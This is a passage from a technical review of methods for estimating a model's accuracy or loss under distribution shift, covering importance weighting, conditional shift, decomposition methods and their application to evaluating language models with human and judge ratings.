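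A broader test combined simulated faults with population changes in twelve TableShift data sets and in data on subscriptions, loan defaults and trip durations. The domain classifier was a logistic regression, and no weight could exceed 5. For the classification tasks, Leest and colleagues report results for seven combinations of data and fault type. Weighting estimated accuracy better than the unadjusted score in all seven, with errors between 25% and 73% smaller, but it estimated F1 worse than the unadjusted score in three. The worst case was the subscription model with out-of-date activity records, where weighting raised the average error in the F1 estimate from 11.4 to 17.0 points, although it reduced the error in the accuracy estimate from 12.6 to 5.0 points.

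Leest and colleagues' method reproduces the known fault in the labelled old data, runs the model on the altered records, and then weights them. This reduced the error in the F1 estimate for the out-of-date records to 8.5 points. It helped even more with trip durations, where weighting alone had made almost no difference. However, the method requires engineers to identify the fault and have records that show how to reproduce it.

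### Images and sound

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation*, compared methods on 18 image classification settings. Some of the shifted collections had new photographs or drawings, while others had versions of existing images with added noise, blur or frost. These are the average errors in the estimated error rate:

| Method | Average error, percentage points |
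|---|---|
| Disagreement between two models | 14.9 |
| Weighting by confidence | 13.8 |
| DoC | 12.7 |
| Average confidence | 12.3 |
| ATC, using maximum confidence | 8.5 |
| COT | 7.7 |
| COT with a threshold | 6.7 |
| Li and colleagues' method with CLIP | 6.5 |

Weighting did badly here, but the weights came from comparing how many source and target images fell into each range of confidence, not from a domain classifier. If a model is as confident on blurred images as on sharp ones but less accurate on the blurred ones, such weights can't correct for the difference. A domain classifier trained on the images might not have helped either, because it could easily tell clean images from heavily corrupted ones, which would mean that the two sets overlap little or not at all.

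COT did much better than in the census comparison. Adding noise to a photograph does not change its label, so the proportion of each label stays the same, as COT requires.

The figures may also reflect a problem with the labelled source data. One of the 18 settings is the standard test set of CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs, with no deliberate shift. Weighting should be almost exactly right there if the labelled source sample is held out from training, but it was off by 13 points, and ATC was off by nearly as much. The models may have already trained on the labelled images, which would have made their source error rates too low. The benchmark also has no unadjusted score, so it does not show whether weighting was worse than making no adjustment.

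Li and colleagues' method uses an outside model, such as CLIP, which was trained on images paired with text. It combines CLIP's predictions with the deployed model's and measures how well the deployed model agrees with the combination. Replacing CLIP with random outputs increased the average error only to 8.1 points, so much of the method's performance seems to come from its other steps, which include a threshold like ATC's.

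The audio test by Naranjo-Alcazar and colleagues did include weights from a domain classifier, a logistic regression. They also computed weights from estimated densities and from distances to the nearest recordings. They tried 14 sizes of labelled set, from 50 to 1,550 of the 1,620 recordings, and repeated each selection 500 times. The best weighting method depended on how they chose the labelled recordings.

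With randomly chosen recordings, the unweighted accuracy was right on average. The density and distance methods made it slightly too high when the labelled set was small. Accuracy still varied widely between random samples, and with 50 recordings its standard error can be as much as 7 points. Naranjo-Alcazar and colleagues consider random selection too unreliable for this reason, but its error is easy to calculate, while the bias from other selection methods depends on weights that may be wrong.

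The labelled recordings all came from the target collection, so how labels related to inputs did not change. The researchers plotted the estimates without reporting average errors, which makes the size of the improvement hard to compare with the census results.

### Predicting the drop from the domain classifier's accuracy

An older approach uses the domain classifier's accuracy instead of its weights. Elsahar and Gallé (2019), in *To Annotate or Not?*, trained a model on one domain and measured how much its accuracy fell on several others with labels. For each of these, they trained a domain classifier and calculated 1 minus twice its error rate. For the best possible classifier and samples of equal size, this value is the total variation distance, which is 0.4 in the running example. They fitted a straight line relating the value to the fall in accuracy, then used it to predict the fall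 on a new domain without labels.

They tested this on reviews from 21 Amazon categories, Yelp and IMDB, which gave 506 pairs of source and target domains. Always predicting the average fall gave a mean error of 5.2 percentage points. The line reduced this to 2.5 points, or 2.2 if the domain classifier received the deployed model's internal representation of the text instead of the text. For part-of-speech tagging, with 56 pairs, the classifier that received the text had an error of 1.24 points, compared with 1.06 for always predicting the average.

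This approach requires labelled data from several other domains and assumes that the new domain will follow the same line, but it does not require covariate shift in the usual sense. Elsahar and Gallé found that three labelled domains were enough for an acceptable error.

The line stops being useful when the domains differ in an obvious but irrelevant way. In another experiment, every source review began with one tag and every target review with a different one. The domain classifier could then separate every pair of domains perfectly, so its accuracy did not show which shifts were harmful. The line's error rose to 4.4 points, the same as always predicting the average, while a line based on the model's calibrated confidence had an error of 2.8. The tags would also ruin a weighted estimate, because they remove all overlap between the domains.

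## What if the relation between inputs and labels has changed too?

After the failed database join, weighting did worse than no adjustment because the relation between recorded activity and the label had changed, which is a conditional shift. The two-group example shows how large the error from such a shift can be and why the evaluator gets no warning of it.

Suppose the model's error rate on B is 0.35 in the target, up from 0.25 in the source, perhaps because the target hospital defines the label differently. Nothing else changes. The true target risk is then 0.4 × 0.05 + 0.6 × 0.35 = 0.23, so the loss has risen by 0.14. The weighted estimate uses only source losses, so it stays at 0.17 and reflects only 0.08 of the 0.14 increase.

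Every check on unlabelled data still passes, because these checks depend only on the inputs, whose distributions haven't changed. The weights average 1, the weighted share of B is 0.6, the effective sample size is 500, and a second classifier can't distinguish the reweighted source from the target. The doubly robust estimate is also 0.17, because its predicted losses come from source labels. Methods that recalibrate the model's confidence on source labels fail for the same reason. The 95% interval for the loss degradation is still 0.053 to 0.107, and more data would only narrow it around 0.08.

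The estimate can also be too high. If the model's error rate on B fell to 0.10 in the target, the true risk would be 0.08, slightly lower than in the source, but the evaluator would still report a rise of 0.08.

### What the impossibility results rule out

As Chen, Zaharia and Zou argue in *Estimating and Explaining Model Performance When Both Covariates and Labels Shift* (2022), no method can avoid this problem without target labels or further assumptions, because target inputs alone carry no information about loss.

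A better-known set of results concerns a different task. Ben-David, Luu and colleagues (2010), in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*, ask when an algorithm can learn a good classifier for the target from labelled source examples and unlabelled target inputs. They consider three assumptions:

- covariate shift holds;
- the two input distributions are similar, as measured by sets of inputs on which two classifiers in the chosen family disagree;
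- some single classifier in that family has a low error on both distributions.

They prove that covariate shift is not enough when combined with only one of the other two assumptions, similar inputs or a good common classifier. For any algorithm and any sample sizes, there is a case where the algorithm has at least a 50% chance of producing a classifier that is wrong on at least half of the target. Earlier work had shown that the other two assumptions are sufficient together, so adding covariate shift to them is redundant.

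The proofs use source inputs at odd multiples of a tiny step along a line and target inputs at even multiples. All source labels are 0, and the target labels are either all 0 or all 1. No input occurs in both distributions, so covariate shift holds trivially in either case, and the data look the same.

Covariate shift holds throughout the proofs, so the theorems don't concern conditional shift. The difficulty comes from a lack of overlap too fine for the chosen classifiers to detect. Ben-David and colleagues add that giving the missing points a tiny probability would formally restore overlap, but the difficulty would remain. The theorems therefore don't show that weighting fails when covariate shift holds, the weights are moderate and the domain classifier can learn them. In *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation*, Ben-David and Urner show that even under very strong assumptions, the total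 number of examples required can grow without limit as the number of possible inputs grows.

A pair of examples in the 2010 paper does involve conditional shift. Suppose the source inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, with label 0 between 0.7 and 0.9 and label 1 everywhere else. The deployed model predicts 1 below 0.7 and 0 above it, so it is wrong only above 0.9 and has a source risk of 0.1. The target contains only inputs above 0.9. If the labels there are still 1, the model is always wrong, and the weighted estimate of the target risk is correctly 1. If they are now 0, the model is always right, but the weighted estimate is still 1, and the unadjusted source risk is much closer to the truth. Ben-David and colleagues used these examples to show that reweighting can make the training of a new model succeed or fail, but the examples apply equally to evaluation.

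### What a few target labels add

We can measure R_q without any assumption about the source by labelling a random sample of target inputs. With 200 labels, the standard error of the measured risk in the example is √(0.23 × 0.77/200), or about 0.03, so the gap of 0.06 between the true risk and the weighted estimate is about two standard errors.

However, the weighted estimate also has a standard error, about 0.019 with 1,000 source examples. Allowing for both errors, the gap is only 1.7 standard errors, and a one-sided test at the 5% level would detect it only about half the time. With 800 target labels, the test would detect it about 80% of the time.

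The 200 labels are more useful as a replacement for the weighted estimate than as a test of it. Under this shift, the weighted estimate has a typical error of 0.063, almost all of it bias, compared with 0.03 for the risk measured on 200 labels. About 45 random target labels would do as well as weighting. When covariate shift holds, the weighted estimate in this example is as accurate as one from about 390 target labels. An evaluator who seriously doubts covariate shift and can get a few hundred labels should probably get them.

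### How much of the rise comes from each kind of shift

With target labels, the evaluator can also estimate how much of a rise in loss comes from each kind of shift. Cai and colleagues developed a method for this called DISDE (distribution shift decomposition) and published the final version in *Operations Research* in 2026.

The model's error rates on the source and the target can be compared input by input only where inputs occur in both. DISDE makes this comparison on a shared distribution, whose density is proportional to

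p(x)q(x) / [p(x) + q(x)].

The shared distribution's density is high only where both p and q are high. The evaluator has no samples from this distribution, so they reweight the source and target examples to represent it. A source example gets a weight proportional to q/(p + q), which equals w/(1 + w), and a target example gets one proportional to p/(p + q), which equals 1/(1 + w). If the two samples are the same size, these are the domain classifier's outputs π and 1 − π.

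Before normalisation, these weights always lie between 0 and 1. A source example with an importance weight of 200 gets a weight of 0.995, only about three times that of an example with an importance weight of 0.5. This makes it harder for a few examples to dominate the average, although there may still be little to compare if the distributions barely overlap.

In the example, the shared distribution is 64% A and 36% B. DISDE moves from the source risk to the target risk in three steps, changing either the inputs or the labels at each step:

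| Inputs | Labels given inputs | Risk | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source | Source | 0.090 | |
| Shared | Source | 0.122 | 0.032 |
| Shared | Target | 0.158 | 0.036 |
| Target | Target | 0.230 | 0.072 |

The three changes add up to the full rise of 0.14. Of this, 0.032 comes from inputs that are common in both distributions but harder than the average source input. Cai and colleagues suggest retraining on reweighted source data if this term is large. Another 0.036 is the effect of conditional shift, which may require new features or new target labels for training. The remaining 0.072 comes from inputs that are more common in the target than in the shared distribution, including any that the source lacks. If this term is large, Cai and colleagues suggest collecting labels for those inputs.

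The conditional shift term is smaller than the 0.06 by which the weighted estimate misses the true risk. B makes up 36% of the shared distribution but 60% of the target, so the change on B has less weight under the shared distribution. The remaining 0.024 is part of the last change, which uses the target's error rates. A small conditional shift term therefore doesn't guarantee that the weighted estimate is accurate. To check its accuracy, the evaluator should compare the estimate directly with the loss on labelled target examples.

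The three changes also depend on the choice of shared distribution. With a density proportional to the smaller of p and q, they would be 0.027, 0.033 and 0.080. Cai and colleagues found that such choices made little difference to their qualitative conclusions. Sampling error may matter more. With 200 target labels and exact weights, the conditional shift term in the example has a standard error of about 0.027, so the evaluator could not distinguish its value of 0.036 from zero.

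### Census data and satellite images

Cai and colleagues applied DISDE to models that predict employment from census data and to models that classify land use from satellite images. These are the contributions to the fall in accuracy, in percentage points:

| Shift | Source to shared inputs | Conditional shift | Shared to target inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| West Virginia to Maryland | 0.78 | 6.29 | 1.35 |
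| Only people up to 25, to all ages | 0.23 | −0.01 | 17.21 |
| Too many people up to 25, to all ages | 2.03 | 0.27 | 5.15 |
| Satellite images, standard training | 2.82 | −0.04 | 4.62 |
| Satellite images, adversarial training | 0.25 | 5.29 | 1.49 |

The researchers produced the conditional shift between West Virginia and Maryland by leaving out education. People in Maryland tend to have more education, which affects employment, so people with the same recorded features had different chances of having a job in the two states. After the researchers added education and refitted the model on West Virginia data alone, accuracy in Maryland rose from 61% to 70%. Someone evaluating the original model could also give education to the domain classifier, provided that both samples record it.

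In the age experiments, the relation between inputs and labels stayed the same, and DISDE correctly attributed almost nothing to conditional shift. When the source contained nobody over 25, nearly all of the fall in performance came from inputs that were rare or absent in the source. Collecting data from all ages and retraining raised accuracy from 66% to 73%. When the source merely contained too many young people, reweighting its data and retraining raised accuracy from 69% to 80%. DISDE still attributed most of the fall in this second case to the last step, so the relative sizes of the two input terms are only a rough guide to whether reweighting will work.

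The satellite models were trained on images from before 2013, and the target images were from 2016 or later. The researchers applied DISDE to each model's internal representation of an image instead of the image itself. With standard training, none of the fall in accuracy came from conditional shift. Domain-adversarial training, which teaches a network to represent source and target images so that a classifier can't tell them apart, reduced the contribution of the change in inputs from 7.4 to 1.7 points. But the contribution of conditional shift rose to 5.3 points, and accuracy on the target images was no better.

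This is a serious problem for an evaluator who uses the deployed model's own embeddings. The better the adversarial training works, the closer the weights are to 1, so the estimated fall in accuracy approaches zero whatever the true fall is.

### How common conditional shift is

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts*, used DISDE to look for conditional shift in census and traffic data. They found 169 pairs of source and target in which accuracy fell by more than 8 percentage points. In 87% of these pairs, conditional shift accounted for more than half of the fall, according to the main analysis, although the paper's introduction gives the share of pairs as 80%. The researchers chose seven examples to represent a range of shifts:

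| Task and shift | Fall in accuracy, percentage points | Due to conditional shift |
|---|---|---|
| Taxi data, New York to Bogotá | 16.1 | 100% |
| Income, California to Puerto Rico | 10.3 | 89% |
| Moving home, Mississippi to Hawaii | 8.3 | 82% |
| Public health coverage, Nebraska to Louisiana | 16.5 | 62% |
| Traffic accidents, California to Oregon | 21.6 | 60% |
| Public health coverage, 2010 to 2017 | 6.4 | 13% |
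| Income, mostly young to mostly older people | 11.2 | 0% |

They simulated the last shift by sampling Californians of different ages, so that it would be almost entirely a covariate shift. Among the natural shifts, only those over time involved prominent changes in the inputs. This may help explain why weighting did well in the census comparison by Białek and colleagues, where the source and target came from the same state one or two years apart.

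The 87% figure probably overstates how common conditional shift is among all deployments, because it covers only pairs with a large fall in accuracy. In several standard benchmarks where the source and target were different demographic groups, Liu, Wang and colleagues found that models trained on the source did nearly as well on the target as models trained on the target, so the relation between inputs and labels must have been similar in those groups. But the evaluator most wants to predict large falls, and in this data they usually came from a shift that weighting can't correct.

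They suspect that missing features are the main cause. Local economic conditions, for example, affect incomes but don't appear in a census record. An image or a text usually contains most of what a person needs to label it, so they expect strong conditional shift to be less common in such data unless the labels are very noisy. *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular $Y|X$-Shifts* (2024) gives the same explanation for the difference between tables and images, and tries to supply some of the missing context with a language model.

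Conditional shift can also be concentrated in a few groups. Liu, Wang and colleagues trained one model on source labels and another on target labels, weighting both samples to match the shared distribution. They then fitted a small decision tree to find where the two models disagreed most. The models for California and Puerto Rico differed most in predicted income for people with a college education in jobs such as management, business and education. Singh, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *Who experiences large model decay and why?*, similarly search for subgroups in which performance has fallen unacceptably, and then for the variables responsible. Such searches help an evaluator decide where to collect more labels. An evaluator who then uses those labels to estimate R_q has to weight each group by its share of the target.

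### Labels that exist only for selected cases

Missing labels in the source can look like a conditional shift. A hospital has blood test results only for patients whose doctors ordered the test, and a bank has repayment records only for people it lent money to. The model's errors on the labeled cases may then be misleading about its errors in general, even on source inputs.

Ulichney and Coston deal with this problem and covariate shift together. They add the assumption that, among source cases with the same inputs, having a label is unrelated to what the label is. Every kind of source input must also have at least some minimum chance of getting a label. If e(x) is the probability that a source case with input x has a label, and D is 1 for cases with labels and 0 for the rest, then

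R_q = E_p[w(X) × D/e(X) × ℓ(f(X), Y)].

Dividing by e makes each labelled case stand for similar cases without labels. Ulichney and Coston use the combined weight w/e in a doubly robust estimator. They estimate w with one classifier and e with another, and fit a model of the conditional loss to the labelled cases.

In the original two-group example, suppose only half of the source cases in A and a fifth of those in B have labels. This leaves 400 labelled cases in A and 40 in B, with an average error rate of 0.068. Weighting these cases by w alone gives a self-normalised estimate of 0.125. The combined weights, 0.5/0.5 = 1 on A and 3/0.2 = 15 on B, give the correct 0.17. But the effective sample size falls from 500 to 106, because 40 cases now represent the whole of B.

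A simpler solution is to train the domain classifier on the target inputs and only the labelled source cases. Its weights are then proportional to w/e, so they correct for both problems under the same assumptions. The advantage of modelling e separately is that it also uses the unlabelled source inputs.

Ulichney and Coston tested their estimator on records from intensive care units in several US hospitals. They trained a model at one hospital and estimated its mean absolute error at three others, whose patients differed in age and ethnicity. In the first test, they used real inputs but simulated the outcomes and which labels were missing, so they knew the true risk. Older patients had a higher risk and were less likely to have labels. Overall, about 30% of source cases had labels.

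Their estimator had the least bias at all three hospitals. An estimator that corrected only for covariate shift was biased upward, and the bias grew as missing labels depended more strongly on age. An estimator that corrected only for missing labels was about right at a comparison hospital with no shift, but not at the others. Their estimator's advantage in root mean square error was less consistent, since the covariate shift estimator did about as well at one hospital and the missing labels estimator at another. The covariate shift estimator was at a disadvantage because the researchers computed its weights from all source inputs but applied them only to the labelled cases.

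A second test used real results from blood tests for four conditions, including signs of heart damage and low oxygen. For some combinations of condition and hospital, the estimated error was significantly higher than the source error, but nobody can check these estimates without the results of tests that doctors didn't order. The added assumption is also doubtful here, because the models used demographics, admission details and the type of unit, while doctors presumably also considered symptoms. If so, tested patients were probably more likely to have the condition than untested patients with the same recorded features.

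Ulichney and Coston also violated each assumption deliberately in simulations, making the violation gradually worse:

| Violation | Effect |
|---|---|
| A hidden variable affects both the label and whether it exists | All estimators became increasingly biased |
| Conditional shift | All estimators became increasingly biased |
| No labels in one tail of the source | Only the estimator that ignored covariate shift became biased |
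| Some target inputs are far from most source inputs | The combined doubly robust estimator had the least bias |

The evaluator can't detect the first two violations from the available data. Under either one, the estimators that combined both corrections still did better than the others over at least part of the range. But conditional shift biased even the best of them, as the two-group example suggests.

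### Assuming that something else stayed the same

If covariate shift is implausible, the evaluator can sometimes make another assumption, such as label shift. Under label shift, the distribution of inputs for each label stays the same, so the weights depend on the label instead of the input.

In the flu example from the start, 80% of flu patients and 10% of others have both fever and a cough, and 2% of the source patients have flu. Suppose 24% of the target patients have both symptoms. If r is the share of target patients with flu, then 0.8r + 0.1(1 − r) = 0.24, so r is 0.2. The weights are 0.2/0.02 = 10 for flu patients and 0.8/0.98 = 0.82 for the rest. A model that predicts flu whenever both symptoms are present is wrong for 20% of flu patients and 10% of others, so its estimated risk rises from 0.102 on the source to 0.12 on the target.

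If we assume covariate shift, the same data give a very different weighted estimate, 0.21. This is because the domain classifier gives more weight to patients with both symptoms, and 86% of those patients in the source don't have flu. The unlabelled inputs are compatible with both assumptions, so the evaluator has to use medical knowledge to decide whether flu has become more common or something else is causing more fever and coughs.

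Chen, Zaharia and Zou propose a broader assumption called sparse joint shift. The labels and a few features may shift together, but the remaining features keep the same distribution given the label and the shifted features:

q(x_rest | x_shifted, y) = p(x_rest | x_shifted, y).

This includes label shift, the special case in which no features shift, and covariate shift confined to a few features. SEES searches for weights that depend only on the label and a few features, and that make the weighted source inputs match the target inputs. The remaining features must differ enough between labels for SEES to estimate how common each label has become. This condition fails if more than half of the features can shift. It also fails in the two-group example, where the group is the only feature, so none remain once it shifts.

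In one of their tests, a model predicted whether people had COVID-19. The researchers raised the share of positive cases from 40% to 80% among older people and to 50% among younger ones. Accuracy fell by 15.5 percentage points. SEES estimated a fall of 16.7 points, a label shift method estimated 26.3, and KLIEP, which assumes covariate shift, estimated 1.6.

They also tested shifts between states or years in census data. These are the root mean square errors in the estimated change in accuracy, in percentage points:

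| Task | Version of SEES for continuous features | Label shift method | KLIEP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employment, between states | 2.9 | 5.2 | 5.2 |
| Income, between states | 1.9 | 3.0 | 3.4 |
| Insurance, between years | 1.7 | 2.1 | 5.0 |

KLIEP did badly even between years, so a shift over time isn't necessarily close to a covariate shift. The table is hard to compare with the earlier census results because it has no unadjusted score and no weights from a domain classifier. In the simulations, SEES often became less accurate as more features shifted, and under pure label shift it did slightly worse than the method designed for that case.

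### A range instead of a single estimate

When no such assumption is convincing, the evaluator can assume a limit on how much the relation may have changed and report the range of risks possible within that limit. Cai and colleagues compare this to sensitivity analysis in causal inference, where researchers ask how strong an unrecorded influence would have to be to cast doubt on a study's conclusion.

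One way to set the limit is to assume that the odds of an error at each input are at most Γ times higher or lower in the target than in the source. With Γ = 1, the error rates are unchanged, and the result is the usual estimate of 0.17. With Γ = 2, the odds of an error on B, which are 1 to 3 in the source, can be anywhere from 1 to 6 to 2 to 3. The error rate is then between 0.143 and 0.40 on B, and between 0.026 and 0.095 on A. The target risk is between

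0.4 × 0.026 + 0.6 × 0.143 = 0.096 and 0.4 × 0.095 + 0.6 × 0.40 = 0.278.

This range contains the true loss of 0.23, because the odds of an error on B rose by a factor of only 1.6. The whole range is also above the source risk of 0.09, so the evaluator can still conclude that the loss has risen, as long as the odds of an error did not fall by a factor of more than about 2.15 in either group. Sampling error widens the range at both ends. For real inputs, the calculation also needs a model of the conditional loss, because the limit applies to the odds at each input.

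The evaluator can't determine Γ from the unlabelled data. If they have labels from earlier years or other hospitals, changes in the model's error rates on similar inputs can suggest a reasonable value. A new definition of the label could still cause a larger change than any of those.

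## Does the method work for language models?

The set-up carries over easily to language models. The input x is a prompt or a whole conversation, the source is a benchmark or a sample of conversations that people have rated, and the target is traffic from real users. The loss can be an error, such as code that fails its tests, or a human rating. A language model can answer the same prompt differently each time, so the conditional loss μ(x) also averages over the model's possible answers.

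The results so far are mixed. Weights alone have done badly in tests on text, sometimes worse than no adjustment. They have done better when combined with predicted ratings.

### New prompts or a new model

If the model stays fixed and only the prompts change, the standard method applies. *Importance Sampling is All You Need* (2025) uses it to predict a model's score on a new coding benchmark from its results on an old one, without running any code. It gets the weights by fitting a neural density model to each set of prompts, though a domain classifier could also estimate them. According to the paper, the distribution of prompts fully determines the expected score once the model and the metric are fixed. This assumes covariate shift, an assumption that can fail if the new benchmark has stricter tests for the same prompt.

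The estimation problem is different when the model changes. Suppose a company has human ratings of its old model's responses and wants to know how people would rate a new model's responses to the same prompts. A domain classifier trained only on the prompts can't distinguish the two sets, so the weights will all be about 1 and the estimate will be close to the old model's average rating, however much better or worse the new model is. The evaluator has to treat the prompt and response together as the input. Because the prompts are the same, the weight of an old response is the new model's probability of producing it divided by the old model's. Researchers call this off-policy evaluation.

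Overlap now has to hold for whole responses, which is a demanding requirement. Suppose there are two options for every token (a word or part of one). The old model gives each option a probability of 50%, and the new model gives them 60% and 40%. The effective share is then about 1 in 50 for responses of 100 tokens and about 1 in 130,000 for responses of 300 tokens.

### Getting overlap from text

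Overlap is hard to achieve even when only the prompts change. A benchmark's prompts often share a format that users rarely type, such as a question followed by four lettered options. A domain classifier that reads the text can separate benchmark prompts from user prompts by format alone, whether or not the format affects the model's errors. The tags that Elsahar and Gallé added to their reviews had the same effect.

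Classifying embeddings instead of text helps because differently worded prompts with similar meanings end up close together. But an embedding can still record the format, and it has many dimensions. Xiang, Zhang and Cai (2026) estimate in *OTROPE* that their 2,048-dimensional embeddings effectively vary in 24 to 29 dimensions. Even then, modest shifts in each dimension can remove most of the overlap. Guerdan, Whitehouse and colleagues (2025) compressed their embeddings to 15 dimensions in *Doubly-Robust LLM-as-a-Judge* and got stable results with 12 or more.

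Weighting by prompt category is even simpler, because the weights can be found by counting the prompts in each category. If group A is everyday questions and group B is maths problems, the running example describes a benchmark with 20% maths and user traffic with 60%. This approach requires a stronger assumption, that the model does equally well on the benchmark's maths problems and on users' maths problems.

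Zhang, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Evaluation of Language Models with Cheap Auxiliary Signals*, show how to get more precise scores of this kind from few labels. Only a random subset of the benchmark has true labels, but every item has cheap signals, such as another model's verdict or the evaluated model's stated confidence. The estimate is

Ȳ_labelled − β (S̄_labelled − S̄_all),

where Y is correctness, S is a cheap signal, and all three averages use the deployment weights. If the labelled items happen to have higher signals than the whole benchmark, and high signals go with correct answers, the estimate comes down accordingly. The signals can be badly biased without biasing the score, because the labelled items are a random subset and the bracket is close to zero on average.

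The variance is multiplied by 1 − (1 − n/M)R², where n of the M items have labels and R² is the share of the variance in weighted correctness that the signals explain. With 100 labels out of 500 and an R² of 0.5, the factor is 0.6, so 100 labels give the variance that about 167 would give alone. Zhang and colleagues proved this for known, bounded weights. In experiments, they estimated accuracy at each level of features such as difficulty, for three models on eight benchmarks. The mean squared error was about 5.5 times smaller than with labels alone, which is encouraging, but they did not test scores weighted for deployment or any other new distribution of prompts.

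### Human ratings and simulated raters

Guerdan and colleagues estimate the average rating that a target population would give a system's responses. Their input combines the content (a prompt and a response) with the rater's characteristics, such as age and race, and both can shift. For example, crowdworkers tend to be younger and more educated than the general population. Selection bias also arises because some raters fail attention checks or give up, perhaps more often when the content is disturbing.

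To help fill in missing human ratings, a language model rates every conversation while playing a person with the given characteristics. These persona ratings may be poor, so the method uses them only as one more feature for predicting human ratings. A doubly robust estimator combines these predictions with the same weights as Ulichney and Coston's estimator, w/e, where e is the probability that a source case has a human rating.

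The classical version of the estimator fits w and e separately and divides one by the other. The Riesz version fits the combined weight β directly, by minimising

E_p[D β(X)²] − 2E_q[β(X)],

where D is 1 for source cases with a rating and 0 for the rest. This is least-squares importance fitting with the rated cases as the source. In the earlier example where half of A and a fifth of B had labels, the minimum is at β = 1 on A and β = 15 on B, which are the correct combined weights.

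They compared estimators on three data sets, with 40 trials per setting:

- In the synthetic data, they knew every distribution exactly.
- PRISM supplied 1,000 real conversations with chatbots. The source conversations were about controversial topics, and the target conversations had no set topic. GPT-5 stood in for the human raters and scored helpfulness from 1 to 100.
- DICES supplied 300 conversations, each with 25 real human ratings of harmfulness from 1 to 4. The source conversations involved one type of harm and the target conversations several.

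For PRISM and DICES, they also shifted the raters' demographics from those of the DICES raters to those of the US population. They varied the size of the shift, the dropout rate and the quality of the persona ratings, which they mostly produced by adding controlled errors to the human ratings. Each cell below gives the average error, then how often the 95% interval contained the true average rating:

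| Method | Synthetic | PRISM | DICES |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unadjusted source average | 0.73, 6% | 1.30, 0% | 0.10, 0% |
| Persona ratings alone | 0.37, 0% | 10.00, 0% | 0.34, 0% |
| Weighting alone | 0.48, 0% | 25.49, 0% | 0.17, 7% |
| Predicted ratings alone | 0.06, 44% | 0.83, 2% | 0.05, 4% |
| RePPI | 0.10, 56% | 0.63, 66% | 0.04, 40% |
| Doubly robust, classical | 0.07, 85% | 0.68, 82% | 0.05, 32% |
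| Doubly robust, Riesz | 0.03, 100% | 0.46, 93% | 0.02, 86% |

RePPI also combines human and persona ratings but assumes that the source and target have the same distribution. The Riesz version had the smallest error on all three data sets, and its intervals were fairly narrow, with average widths of 0.28, 1.68 and 0.09.

Weighting alone was far worse than no adjustment on PRISM. The paper defines this estimator as a plain average of the weighted ratings, without dividing by the average weight, which may explain much of the error. If the true average rating were 75, weights that averaged a third too low would make the estimate 25 points too low. Self-normalising would remove that error. The doubly robust estimators multiply the weights by prediction errors instead of whole ratings, so a wrong average weight affects them much less.

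It isn't clear why the Riesz version beat the classical one, because it fits one ratio instead of two and also uses a different loss function, least squares. The comparison of the two versions doesn't include a domain classifier trained on the target and only the rated source cases, which would also fit a single ratio. Fitting a single ratio seems the likelier reason, since least squares did worst in Hines and Miles's comparison.

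On PRISM and DICES, the Riesz intervals reached their intended 95% coverage only when the persona ratings had a correlation of at least 0.65 with the human ratings, and they became unreliable when the covariate shift was large. On DICES, the correlation was 0.23 for GPT-4o mini and 0.43 for GPT-5. Coverage with several real models was about as good as with artificial persona ratings at a correlation of 0.6, but the intervals will probably be somewhat too narrow.

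The experiments also favored the method in two ways. Guerdan and colleagues controlled the size of the shift by mixing target conversations into the source, which created some overlap between the two. They also assumed that people with the same recorded characteristics would rate the same content alike in both populations, and did not test what happens if this is false.

### Rating a new model with an old model's responses

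Landesberg and Narayan (2025), in *Causal Judge Evaluation*, tested weighting after a change of model. They used 4,961 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots' answers. The old model was Llama 3.3 70B. The alternatives were the same model with a new random seed, the same model with different instructions, a larger Llama model, and a model that deliberately gave confusing, low-quality answers. GPT-5 and a judge model about 16 times cheaper both scored every response, and GPT-5's scores served as the ground truth. They calculated the weights from the probabilities that the models assigned to the old model's responses, not with a domain classifier.

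With the raw weights, the effective sample size was below 1% of the actual sample for the three alternatives that really differed from the old model. It was only 26% for the model with a new seed, where every weight should have been 1, so the probabilities must have been unreliable. Landesberg and Narayan then smoothed the weights using the judge's scores, which raised the effective sample size to between 82% and 95% for the three alternatives. The weighted estimates still ranked pairs of models correctly only 47% of the time, slightly worse than guessing.

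The covariance formula for the change in risk helps explain this. An effective share of 95% means the weights have a standard deviation of about 0.23, so the weighted score can differ from the old model's average by at most 0.23 standard deviations of the individual scores. Smoothing must have removed most of the correction along with the noise.

Landesberg and Narayan blame poor coverage and propose a diagnostic for it, called target-typicality coverage. They count a response as typical of the new model if its surprisal per token under that model is no higher than the 90th percentile for the model's own responses. The diagnostic is the share of the old model's responses that are typical of the new model. This share was 80% for the model with a new seed and 19% to 49% for the others. They advise against weighting when it is below 70%.

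They also derive a lower limit on the standard error of any weighted estimate:

σ × (α/√(βn)) × √(1 + χ²),

where α is the new model's share of typical responses (0.9), β is the old model's share, n is the number of old responses, and σ is the smallest standard deviation of the true score for any given typical response. The term χ² measures how differently the two models distribute their typical responses. For the three alternatives, they report that these factors raise the limit 24 to 61 times. By the formula, however, coverage of 19% raises it only about 2.1 times and coverage of 49% about 1.3 times. Most of the loss of precision therefore seems to come from differences among the typical responses, which the coverage diagnostic doesn't measure. A model could pass the 70% threshold and still be a poor candidate for weighting.

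Avoiding weights worked much better. Landesberg and Narayan ran each new model on the prompts, scored its responses with the cheap judge, and converted these scores to expected GPT-5 scores using a sample of the old model's responses. With an adjustment for response length, this method ranked 94.4% of pairs correctly. A doubly robust version with weights ranked 94.1% correctly. Generating new responses is usually cheap, so an evaluator seldom has to rely on old ones.

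This approach assumes that the conversion between the two kinds of score still holds for the new model. Landesberg and Narayan check it by collecting 50 to 200 true scores for each new model and testing whether the average error is zero. Three of the four alternatives passed. The converted scores of the deliberately bad model were too high by 0.31 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the test detected this easily.

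### Borrowing from the nearest response

Xiang and colleagues also combine cheap judges with human ratings of an older model, but they choose the weights by optimal transport. Their method, OTROPE, matches the target's examples to the rated ones so that the total distance between their embeddings is as small as possible. Without smoothing, each rated example's weight is the share of target examples for which it is the nearest neighbour. The weights always add up to 1, so unlike density ratios, they can't all fall to zero.

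That collapse made the doubly robust estimator fail in the simulations. At a large shift, the average weight was below 0.0006 in 95% of samples of 1,000, although the true average is 1. The correction was therefore close to zero, and the estimate depended almost entirely on a bad predictor. Checking the average weight would have revealed this. At the same shift, the average error was 9.9 for the doubly robust estimator and 4.6 for OTROPE, which is better but still large.

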